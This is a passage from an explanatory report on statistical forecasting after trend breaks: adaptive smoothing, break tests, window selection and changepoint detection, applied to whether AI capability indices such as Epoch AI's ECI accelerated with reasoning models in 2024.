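| Trigg and Leach, $\beta$ of 0.2 | 1.46 | 1.93 |
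| The same, with $M$ starting at 2 | 2.07 | 1.83 |
| The same, with $M$ starting at 1 and each $\alpha$ applied a quarter late | 3.57 | 1.73 |
| Trigg and Leach, $\beta$ of 0.1 | 2.46 | 1.70 |

With a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5, the forecast is almost as close in the fourth quarter of 2024 as it is under the adaptive rule, and it recovers much faster because $\alpha$ doesn't shrink when the errors change sign. If each adaptive $\alpha$ is applied a quarter late, the forecast misses the second large gain but corrects quickly in 2025, because $\alpha$ is still high when the first negative error arrives. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\alpha$ drops to 0.005 in the third quarter of 2025, after an error of 2 points, so the forecast hardly moves.

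A higher $\alpha$ also passes more measurement error into the forecast. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, the model behind the 6.6-point gain, a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. With an $\alpha$ of 0.58, 58% of any error in that gain enters the next forecast, compared with 20% under a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2.

The gap between the rules grows with the forecast horizon, and most users care more about the next year or two than the next quarter. Smoothing the gains at 0.2 is equivalent to applying Holt's method to the scores with a level constant of 1 and a slope constant of 0.2. At the end of 2024, with the frontier at 142.7, the fixed rule forecast gains of 3.6 points a quarter and the adaptive rule 5.6. Extended six quarters to mid-2026, these give 164.3 and 176.2, while a damped version of the fixed rule, with $\phi$ at 0.9, gives 155.8. The series reached 162.5, closest to the undamped fixed rule.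 From September 2025, however, the adaptive rule's forecast for mid-2026 was closer, at 161.7 against 159.1 for the fixed rule.

Ten quarters with only one burst are too little data to support general conclusions about either method. The adaptive rule has the larger total error here only because of the first three quarters of 2025, and its total error over the other seven is smaller than the other method's. If the gains had stayed above 6 points, the adaptive rule would have had the smaller total error overall.

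### What larger comparisons found

Early evidence seemed to strongly favour adaptive smoothing. W. M. Chow reported in 1965 that an adaptive model beat a fixed one on 68 of 69 series, and several textbooks repeated the result. Chow's method computed three forecasts each period, one with the current $\alpha$ and two with values 0.05 higher and lower. If one of the neighbouring values gave a smaller error, it became the new $\alpha$.

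Gardner (1983), in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*, doubted Chow's result because some of the series were stable, so an adaptive model had no changes to adapt to. He then found that Chow had mistakenly left the final slope term out of the forecast formula, which made both models lag behind any trend. The adaptive model could reduce the lag by raising $\alpha$, but the fixed model, with $\alpha$ held at 0.1, could not. The comparison therefore largely measured how well each model compensated for the missing term.

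Four of the 69 series survived, and Gardner reran them with the correct formula. On random noise around a constant average, the adaptive model had a mean squared error of 692, against 587 for a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1. On a series whose neighbouring values were strongly related, the adaptive model's error was much lower, at 156 against 356, because it kept $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.9 most of the time. On a series that fluctuated widely and then fell to a constant level with little fluctuation, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 was more accurate than the adaptive model.

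The remaining series most resembles an acceleration in AI progress because it was flat for the first half and then rose sharply. Over the whole series, the fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 did best, with an error of 851 against 979. After the rise began, both the adaptive model and a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 did better than the fixed 0.1, but the adaptive model's improvement was smaller than the extra error it had built up during the flat half.

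Gardner himself says that four series are too few to settle much, and his case rests more on other evidence he collected. Steinar Ekern had re-examined four further studies that favoured adaptive methods and found none convincing. Three large comparisons, by Dancer and Gray in 1977, Makridakis and Hibon in 1979, and Makridakis and colleagues in 1982, had found little difference between adaptive and fixed constants. Gardner concluded in his 1985 review of the field that there was no credible evidence for any of the many forms of adaptive smoothing.

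Simpler methods also beat the adaptive ones when judged on cost instead of accuracy. In a 1993 study that Gardner describes, Flores and colleagues compared methods on 967 demand series from a distributor of electronic components, adding up the cost of excess stock and lost sales. Simple smoothing with a fixed constant had the lowest cost for items with profit margins above 10%, and the median of past demand had the lowest cost for the other items.

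Despite these findings, adaptive smoothing may suit a user who cares mainly about the first few errors after a break. Average accuracy over a whole series depends mostly on its quiet stretches, so it is a poor measure of how well a method serves that user, who might accept somewhat worse forecasts in calm years. However, the ECI example suggests comparing the adaptive rule with a higher fixed $\alpha$ as well as with the usual low one.

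There are also practical arguments for adaptive models, which Gardner accepts. They may reduce the need for people to step in, and they spare the forecaster from choosing a constant, which is hard to test on a series with little history. Chow's method needs no prior information, but Trigg and Leach's needs an initial estimate of the mean absolute deviation, which a new AI measure lacks. Trigg and Leach's method is still available in commercial software. In Infor's *Adaptive-response-rate single exponential smoothing (Trigg & Leach)*, the user sets only $\beta$, and adaptation can begin at a chosen point in the data so that the formulas have time to find a better starting value for $\alpha$.

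A forecaster can also adapt the smoothing constant less often, by refitting it to the whole history. Fildes and colleagues found that, on 261 telecommunications series, refitting the constants for each forecast worked better than choosing them once or setting them arbitrarily. Gardner notes that those series were unusually well behaved, so the result may not hold for less regular ones.

### Attempts to repair the method

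Most later designs are meant to keep $\alpha$ from drifting when there has been no break. D. C. Whybark's 1973 rule uses thresholds to keep $\alpha$ at a low normal value and raise it only after errors that are large relative to their standard deviation. This keeps the forecast steady in calm periods, but the user has to know the standard deviation in advance. Whybark's study was one of the four that Ekern found unconvincing.

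Jun (1992), in *A Design of Adaptive Exponential Smoothing Using a Change Detection Statistic*, replaced Trigg's signal with a statistic designed to detect random changes in level. In simulations, the method had a smaller mean squared error than ordinary exponential smoothing in almost all cases. However, real series may not contain the kind of change that the method was designed for, as simulated series do.

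Nancy Kirkendall's proposal, also from 1992, comes closest to addressing the problem of interpreting a jump in AI scores. It runs four models side by side, one for a steady series, one for an outlier, one for a level shift and one that mixes the other three. As data arrive, the probability of each model changes, and the forecast changes with it. A forecaster would not have to decide what a surprise means on the day it appears. But Kirkendall tested the method on only two series and, as Gardner points out, did not compare it with a benchmark.

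A single good result is weak evidence that a repair to adaptive smoothing works. Mentzer and Gomes set the level constant, $\alpha$, equal to the latest percentage error, so a 30% miss gives an $\alpha$ of 0.3. They reported the best results of any method to date on one forecasting competition's data. But James Taylor found their method the worst of all the smoothing methods he tested on a later competition's data, by every error measure. Gardner could not explain the contradiction.

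Taylor's own method did better. Taylor (2004), in *Smooth Transition Exponential Smoothing*, starts from the complaint that adaptive methods have tended to produce unstable forecasts and have performed poorly in empirical studies. His remedy is to let past data determine how $\alpha$ should respond to an error:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,a+bV_t}}$$

$V_t$ can be the latest error, its absolute size or its square, and the forecaster fits $a$ and $b$ to the history of the series. The sign of $b$ determines whether $\alpha$ rises or falls as $V_t$ increases. Suppose $V_t$ is the squared error and $a$ is 1.39, so that $\alpha$ is 0.2 when the error is zero. An error of 4.5 then raises $\alpha$ to 0.65 if $b$ is −0.1 and lowers it to 0.03 if $b$ is +0.1. A series whose past surprises turned out to be lasting shifts should lead to a negative $b$, and one whose surprises were mostly outliers to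 a positive $b$, a distinction that Trigg and Leach's rule cannot make.

Squaring the error also removes the weakness that slowed the forecast's adjustment in 2025, because $\alpha$ no longer depends on the error's direction. With $b$ at −0.1, the error of −3.39 in the first quarter of that year would have produced an $\alpha$ of 0.44 instead of 0.10.

In the largest test, Taylor made 25,704 one-month-ahead forecasts, 18 for each of 1,428 monthly series. His method had the lowest average percentage error of all the methods tested, by a significant margin, and was among the best on the other measures. Gardner regards it as the only adaptive method shown to be significantly more accurate than simple smoothing with a fixed constant. Such an improvement is easiest to show in one-month-ahead forecasts, and the result doesn't establish that the method helps a forecast two years ahead.

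The method also needs earlier surprises whose outcome the forecaster already knows, a requirement that is harder to meet with AI data. In Taylor's simulations, the method could beat the other methods when the fitting and test data both contained a level shift, or both contained an outlier. At the end of 2024, the quarterly ECI series contained two large positive errors, both from the same family of models, and nobody yet knew whether the gains would last.

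## How much of the old data should be kept after a break?

A forecaster who refits a trend line after a break must choose which scores to include. Using only the scores since the break gives the right slope on average, but with so few points, any one estimate may be far off (high variance). Using the whole history provides more points, but the older scores pull the slope toward the old trend (bias). Exponential smoothing avoids an explicit choice by giving older scores progressively less weight.

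### How noisy a new slope is

Suppose $n$ scores are evenly spaced, $h$ years apart, and scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the fitted slope, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true slope, is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{h\sqrt{n(n^2-1)}}$$

A $\sigma$ of 2 points is reasonable for the ECI, since Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies about that much from measurement error alone. With quarterly data, $h$ is 0.25.

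| Quarterly scores since the break | Standard error, points a year | Best weight on new slope, true change of 7 | Best weight, true change of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Going from four scores to eight cuts the standard error of the fitted line's slope by about two thirds, because there are more scores and they cover a longer period.

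The last two columns come from blending the slopes. Let the forecaster know the old slope well, and let the true new slope differ from it by $d$. The blend puts weight $w$ on the new estimate and $1-w$ on the old slope. Its noise has variance $w^2SE^2$, and its bias is $(1-w)d$, so its expected squared error is

$$w^2\,SE^2 + (1-w)^2d^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\,SE^2=(1-w)d^2$, and therefore

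$$w = \frac{d^2}{d^2+SE^2}$$

With three scores and a true change of 7 points a year, the blended slope is typically wrong by 4.4 points a year, compared with 5.7 for the new estimate alone and 7 for the old slope. After eight scores, blending improves on the new estimate by less than 2%, so the old slope is only worth keeping for the first year or so. If the true change is 3 points a year, the old slope remains useful for about twice as long.

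### Why the best weight is hard to find

The formula uses the true $d$, but the forecaster has only an estimate. Noise makes the square of the observed difference between the slopes too large on average, because its expected value is $d^2+SE^2$. Subtracting $SE^2$ corrects for this, and the weight becomes one minus the ratio of $SE^2$ to the squared observed difference, or zero if that is negative. An observed difference of 7 after three scores then gives a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.60. A forecaster could also replace $d^2$ with the typical squared size of past changes in slope, but AI has had few such changes to average.

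The old slope may be uncertain too, which is a reason to put more weight on the new one. Forecasters also often pick the breakpoint after looking at the data. Someone who searches for the date where the slopes differ most will find a difference even in pure noise, and the standard error above doesn't account for this search.

The old data can also help in a way the formula leaves out. If the series changed slope without jumping, the new line starts where the old one ended. Fixing that starting point reduces the standard error of the slope after three quarterly scores from 5.7 points a year to 2.1. But if there was a jump, fixing the starting point biases the slope estimate, so even someone who only wants the slope needs to know whether the level shifted. A 6-point jump would add about 10 points a year to the estimate after three scores, and still about 4 after eight.

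### Testing whether there was a break

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the standard test for a break at a known date. (This is the economist Gregory Chow, not the W. M. Chow who studied adaptive smoothing.) The forecaster fits one line to all $n$ scores and then separate lines before and after the date. If $S_1$ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line and $S_2$ the sum around the two lines, the statistic for a straight-line trend is

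$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

A large test statistic means the second line improves the fit by more than chance would explain. With only one new observation, the test amounts to checking whether that point lies inside the old line's prediction interval.

Testing the eleven quarterly ECI scores for a break between the second and third quarters of 2024 gives an $F$ of 6.9. If a forecaster had chosen that date in advance, there would be about a 2.2% chance of a value this large without a break. But this is the largest value among the eight dates that leave at least two scores on each side. Multiplying the chance by eight, a cautious correction for picking the largest value, raises it to 18%.

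The test also doesn't distinguish a jump from a change in slope. Here the two lines are about 6 points apart at the break, and their slopes are 8.4 and 13.7 points a year. The difference in slope is 5.3 points a year with a standard error of 2.9, which is weak evidence that the slope changed, even if we treat the break date as known.

The $F$ test requires a date chosen in advance and assumes independent errors with a constant variance. A significant result doesn't confirm the date, because, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, it may reflect a change at some other time. A forecaster who tests for a break at the launch of a famous model may get a positive result because of something that happened six months earlier.

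When the date of the break is unknown, researchers usually compute the test statistic for every candidate date and compare the largest with a higher critical value. In his lectures *Structural Breaks*, the econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012) recommends excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, where the estimates are unreliable. He applied the test to a forecasting equation for US GDP with about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard large-sample tables put the probability of getting a result this strong without a break at 0.8%. A bootstrap, which estimates that probability from simulated data, put it at 10.6%, too high to count as strong evidence of a break.

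Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap for these tests. In their version, the forecaster fits the model without a break, multiplies each residual by a random number such as +1 or −1, and adds the results to the fitted values to make a simulated series. Repeating the search on several hundred of these series shows how large the biggest statistic gets when there is no break.

Bai and Perron (2003) extended the search to several breaks in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*. Their algorithm finds the set of break dates that minimises the total squared residuals without trying every combination. To decide how many breaks to accept, the forecaster first tests no break against one or more, then one against two, and so on until a test finds no further break. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level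 for each when allowing up to five breaks.

This procedure assumes that every regime fills a reasonable share of the sample, usually at least 15%. Estima notes in the documentation for its econometric software that the procedure can handle a change in a trend's level, with or without a change in slope, but not a change in slope without a jump. AI forecasters most often look for this last kind of break, and Epoch AI's two joined segments are an example. Testing the quarterly gains for a change in their average avoids the problem, because a change in the trend's slope becomes a shift in the average gain.

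All these tests are weakest at the end of the series, which is the part that matters most for a forecast. Hansen describes a test for that case that compares the latest few observations with every earlier block of the same length. With eight old quarterly scores and three new ones, there are only six earlier blocks, so the latest block would be the most unusual about one time in seven even without a break.

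A test can find a break and still leave its date very uncertain. For Hansen's GDP equation, the best estimate of the break date was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another from 1981 to 2011. Hansen says there is no good theory of how to forecast when there are breaks. He advises estimating the break date, using only the data after it, and applying economic judgment to the result.

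### Choosing how far back to start

Even when a break is real and its date is known, keeping some of the data from before it can give better forecasts than discarding it all, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Each older observation adds to the bias, but it may reduce the variance by more. Keeping old data helps most when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the series is noisier after it.

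When the forecaster is estimating an average and the noise hasn't changed, their formula for the best share of old observations in the sample simplifies to $1/(2v\delta^2)$, where $v$ is the number of observations since the break and $\delta$ is the size of the break in standard deviations of the noise. A slope change of 7 ECI points a year shifts the average quarterly gain by 1.75 points, roughly one standard deviation of the gains in the example series. After four new quarters, the best share is one eighth, so the forecaster should keep at most one old quarter. If the slope changed by half as much, the best share is one half, so the forecaster should keep four old quarters.

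This again requires knowing the size of the break, so Pesaran and Timmermann tested methods that don't. One is cross-validation, which sets aside the latest observations, forecasts them from windows with different starting dates, and keeps the starting date that gives the best forecasts. (Epoch AI has used cross-validation to compare candidate curves for the ECI.) Another method averages the forecasts from every possible starting date. The newest observations are in every window and the oldest in only a few, so older data get gradually less weight, much as in exponential smoothing.

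Each experiment used 5,000 simulated series in which one variable depended on its own past and on a second variable. In the runs below, each series had 100 observations and the break came after the 75th. Each figure is the mean squared error in forecasting the next observation, divided by the error from using all the data, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Change after observation 75 | Post-break data, true date known | Post-break data, date estimated | Cross-validation, no date | Average over windows, no date |
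|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Small change in a coefficient | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Large change in a coefficient | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| More noise only | 1.174 | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

After a small break, averaging forecasts from different data windows was more accurate than estimating the break's date and discarding the earlier data. After a large break, discarding was clearly better, because the break was easier to locate. When only the noise increased, discarding old data made the forecasts about 20% worse. A forecaster who can't tell a large break from a small one might prefer averaging, since it gives up part of the gain from discarding after a large break but loses little accuracy if there was no break.

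Even in the large-break runs, the estimated break date averaged 62, well before the true date of 75, so the "post-break" forecasts accidentally included a fair amount of old data. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that this probably helped, because so few observations followed the break.

These simulations had 25 observations after the break, equivalent to more than six years of quarterly data, and tested forecasts only one step ahead. Pesaran and Timmermann advise using at least two or three observations per estimated parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six scores. Their earlier paper, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, adds that large-sample theory can be a poor guide even when the full series is long, because the post-break part is usually short. It also finds that the best window depends on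 the direction of the break as well as its size.

The quarterly ECI series shows how this can work out with very little data. The next table gives forecasts for the second quarter of 2026, when the score was 162.5. "New data" means scores from the third quarter of 2024 on. The blend uses the same scores but applies the first weighting formula to pull their slope towards an old slope of 8 points a year, with $d$ set to the observed difference and $\sigma$ set to 2.

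| Forecast made at the end of | All data | New data only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 167.2 | 179.3 | 170.7 |
| Q1 2025 | 166.5 | 166.3 | 162.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 165.2 | 163.1 | 161.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 163.3 | 160.5 | 159.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 162.9 | 161.0 | 160.3 |

At the end of 2024, the new data consisted of two scores, and the line through them missed by almost 17 points. Blending halved that error. By the third quarter of 2025, the blend was the least accurate of the three because its slope was still partly based on a pace that had ended more than a year before.

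Using all the data did best on average, but partly by luck. The jump in late 2024 steepened the line fitted to all the data to 15 to 17 points a year, which made up for the line being too low at the end of the series. The comparison also assumes the forecaster knew the break date and the old slope, which became clear only later.

### Shifting the line without changing its slope

If forecasters believe that the level of the trend has shifted but its slope hasn't, they don't need to refit the model. They can use an *intercept correction*, which adds the latest forecast error to every future forecast. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows that this completely removes the bias after a one-off shift in level that happened before the forecast, but not if the slope also changed.

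Correcting a forecast by adding the latest error is noisy because that error includes chance as well as the shift. For a known trend line with independent scatter, adding one error doubles the variance of the forecast error. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, the correction reduces the mean squared error only when the true shift is larger than 2 points. It cuts the mean squared error from 40 to 8 for a 6-point shift, but raises it from 4 to 8 if there was no shift. Averaging the last four errors instead increases the variance by only a quarter, provided all four came after the break.

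After a slope change, the correction removes only the gap that has already opened. Suppose that one year ago, progress sped up by 7 points per year. The old line is now 7 points too low and will be 21 points too low in two years. The correction removes 7 of those 21 points.

Clements and Hendry tried corrections on a model of UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data up to 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993, a period in which the long-run relationship between the three appeared to change. The next table shows the typical error for wages, in per cent, calculated from the average error and the spread that they report.

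| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.7 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Add the latest error | 1.2 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Model of growth rates only | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

In forecasts three years ahead, adding the latest error reduced the average error from 8.9% to 3.2% but increased the spread from 3.7% to 12.2%. The forecasts were much less biased but less accurate overall. Averaging four errors instead kept most of the reduction in bias and added less noise.

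The growth-rate model did even better at that distance. It left out the long-run relationship between wages, prices and unemployment and projected growth from the latest values, so it could not pull the forecasts back towards a relationship that no longer held. The equivalent for the ECI is to start from the latest frontier score and add the trend's yearly gain. This adjusts to a level shift at once, but it also carries any error in that score into every later forecast.

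### Putting a probability on each possible break date

With all the methods so far, the forecaster either chooses a break date or ignores dates altogether. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead consider every possible date by assigning a probability to each *run length*, the number of observations since the last break. Their method also needs a prior probability of a break in each period, which is $1/\lambda$ if breaks come once every $\lambda$ periods on average.

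When a new observation arrives, the method works through these steps:

1. For each possible run length, calculate how likely the new observation was, given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply the result by the run's previous probability and by $1-1/\lambda$. This is the case in which the run continues, so its length grows by one.
3. For the case in which the run ends here, multiply by $1/\lambda$ instead and add up the results over all run lengths. This total goes to a run length of zero, and a new regime begins with the next observation.
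4. Divide everything by the overall total so that the probabilities sum to one.
5. Update each run's estimates with the new observation. A run of length zero starts from the prior, with no data.
6. Forecast the next observation separately for each run length, and average the forecasts using the probabilities as weights.

Suppose the quarterly ECI gains averaged 2.0 points in the old regime, gains vary around their regime's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and breaks come once in 20 quarters. Before seeing any data from a new regime, the forecaster expects its gains to average 3.5 points, with enough uncertainty that a single gain could easily be 3 points higher or lower.

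The gain of 6.6 points in the third quarter of 2024 is about 32 times as likely under a new regime as under the old one, which raises the probability that a new regime began that quarter from 5% to 63%. After the next quarter's gain of 6.1, the probability that the old regime has ended is 98%. The method then forecasts a gain of 5.7 points for the first quarter of 2025, close to the adaptive smoothing rule's 5.6. The actual gain was 2.2, so the high probability of a break did not help the method predict how fast the new regime would be.

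It did recover sooner. After the gain of 2.2, another break or a return to the old pace became more likely, and its next forecast fell to 4.0, while the adaptive rule's was still 5.25. The actual gain was 3.1.

The probability of a new regime after one surprise depends heavily on $\lambda$. If breaks are expected once in 250 quarters, that probability is only 11% after the gain of 6.6, but rises to about 80% after the second large gain. Adams and MacKay use 250 or 1,000 in their examples, which include 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well and more than a century of weekly data on mining disasters. Series that long contain enough breaks to check whether a value of $\lambda$ is sensible, but the ECI has too few, so $\lambda$ has to be chosen by judgment.

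The method assumes that observations within a regime are independent, which is doubtful for two gains from the same family of models. It also assumes that the regimes are unrelated, so the old slope can't help predict the new one. Old data influence the forecast only in proportion to the probability that the break hasn't happened. A forecaster who expects the new pace to resemble the old one can build that into the prior, but this adds another assumption. Adams and MacKay demonstrate the method on three real series but don't compare its forecast errors with those of other methods.

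### How long the new trend has to last

All of these methods are useful only if the new regime lasts longer than it takes to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann explicitly assume that no further break occurs in the forecast period. Adams and MacKay's method allows for further breaks, but its forecast for what follows one is based only on the prior.

In quarterly ECI data, the standard error of a new slope falls to 1.2 points a year after eight scores. If breaks arrive at random, once in eight quarters on average, a new trend has about a 34% chance of lasting another eight quarters and only a 12% chance of also lasting through a two-year forecast after that. If breaks arrive once in 20 quarters on average, the chances are 66% and 44%.

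## Did AI progress break from its trend in 2024?

The ECI frontier has climbed faster since 2024 than before. By autumn 2026 the faster pace had lasted about two years, long enough to measure the new slope fairly well. Forecasters still disagree about when the change happened, whether it was mainly a jump or a change in slope, and how much of it comes from the tests.

### Two joined lines and a date in April

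Epoch AI first reported the acceleration using scores up to December 2025. It fitted two straight segments, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on the index since December 2021. Of the 5,000 breakpoint dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

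Two segments always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits using the AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise extra parameters and for which lower values are better. Adding the second segment lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. By the AIC, the data support two segments 13.5 times as strongly as one, but applying the usual correction for small samples to Epoch's figures reduces this to about 4. Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, with replacement. Two segments had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%.

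The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. They are wide partly because only six of the 17 models came out before the breakpoint, four of them before 2023, when benchmark results were sparse. GPT-3.5's score of 118.6, for instance, has a 90% interval of 104 to 122. Epoch says that leaving out the pre-2023 models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

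*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the change in the same month, with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under its threshold of 2 for an acceleration. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the index grew out of that paper. METR's time horizon is a more independent check. Epoch finds that the time horizon's growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. *A Rosetta Stone* cites METR's earlier estimate of a possible change from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

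### What reasoning models added

The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. The model learns to write out many intermediate steps before answering, and it can often solve harder problems when it can use more computing power for those steps. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

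In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI replaced the joined segments with a separate line for each type of model. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6. Epoch counts all models up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it names. It counts all later models as reasoning.

Separate lines don't have to meet, so they can show a jump. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

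Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide evidence for a jump of roughly this size. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks before its reasoning model R1, which it made by further training V3's base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The two models are otherwise much the same, so reasoning training seems to have added between 6 and 7 points. This is only one pair, but it avoids comparing models released far apart in time.

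### Did the break come before o1-preview?

Epoch's interval for the ECI breakpoint ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. If the frontier was already accelerating by then, the release of those models can't fully explain the acceleration.

An independent analyst reached a similar date from METR's series. The analyst fitted two joined segments to the logarithm of the horizon and repeated the fit several thousand times, leaving out a random 20% of the models each time. Two segments usually had a lower BIC than one. The median breakpoint was 2024.31, or late April 2024, with a 5th percentile of 2023.00 and a 95th of 2024.36.

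This range extends far on the early side but ends abruptly in mid-May, within days of the release of GPT-4o. This may reflect where the data points happen to fall. The range also understates the real uncertainty, because the samples share most of their data. For a well-behaved statistic, the spread across samples that each leave out a fifth of the points is only about half the true standard error. Epoch's date for the same organisation's series, October 2024, is well outside the range and comes after the release of o1-preview.

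The method may explain the early dates. Joined segments can't represent a jump, so if the frontier jumped in September, the fitted line has to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. Epoch's two separate ECI lines show how much earlier, because the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. So a joined fit to a September jump could easily put the breakpoint in April, even if nothing happened that month.

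However, non-reasoning models also improved quickly in 2024. Epoch's slope of 6 points a year for them depends heavily on GPT-4's long lead in 2023. Refitting the line to the nine later record-holders, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, gives a slope of 10.8. The reasoning slope is then about 1.3 times the non-reasoning slope, down from about 2.2 times, while the jump in September 2024 stays close to 5 points.

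Leaving out GPT-4 also removes a real stall from the record, so 10.8 isn't necessarily the better estimate. But the change in the estimate shows that the evidence for a jump is stronger than the evidence for a doubled slope. A forecaster in late 2026 can measure the current slope directly and doesn't need to determine how slow progress was in 2023. The old slope matters more to someone estimating how often, and by how much, the pace of AI progress changes.

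The faster progress before September could also have come from the same training methods. Some commentators suspect that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on checkable problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, without training it to write long chains of reasoning. The analyst who refitted METR's data also fitted separate trend lines to the two types of model and concluded that reasoning probably caused the change, although developers may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. Epoch makes a similar point about its own labels. Reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all spread within a few months of each other, so the trend lines can't separate their effects.

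### Which curve forecast best?

Predicting later scores is a stricter test of a curve than fitting past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants.

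| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line per type of model | Can change, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint if the BIC favours it | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises, depending on $p$ |
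| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch tested the curves with *expanding-window cross-validation*, which imitates making forecasts as new data arrives. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, forecast the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first ECI window ended in June 2024 and the first METR window in January 2024. Epoch calculated errors for the next observation and for all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use six months as the main horizon, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having only a short history to test on.

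It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines were meant to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions held for all four.

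Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models was the most accurate approach across the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line was most accurate.

To check how robust each ranking was, Epoch removed one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data for the daily series, and ranked the curves again. Epoch also classed a curve as "best-performing" if it beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test. On each of the three measures that accelerated, several other accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

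Six months is too short to distinguish the curves. In the earlier example of steady curvature, the curve is 6 points above the straight line after two years but less than 0.4 points above it after six months, which is well within measurement error. Curves that are indistinguishable over six months may therefore give very different forecasts for 2028.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. The first ECI and METR windows contained no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and nobody could have known then that splitting them off would be useful. Cross-validation tests the numbers in a formula on later data, but Epoch had already seen that data when it chose the formula. The result is good evidence that 2024 was different, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster could have used the split to predict the change.

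The study was also a weak test for a slowdown. Epoch restricted the five smooth curves to constant or accelerating progress, so only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown slower progress later.

### Could the tests have bent the trend?

The ECI and METR's horizon might agree because both have the same flaw. Since 2024, researchers have released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. These benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, and their fitted steepness is about 1.5 times as high on average. The ECI formula allows for differences in steepness, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same type of S-shaped curve, which is only roughly true. If the new benchmarks made the ECI weight reasoning more heavily, the ECI would rise faster even if the pace of general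 progress had not changed.

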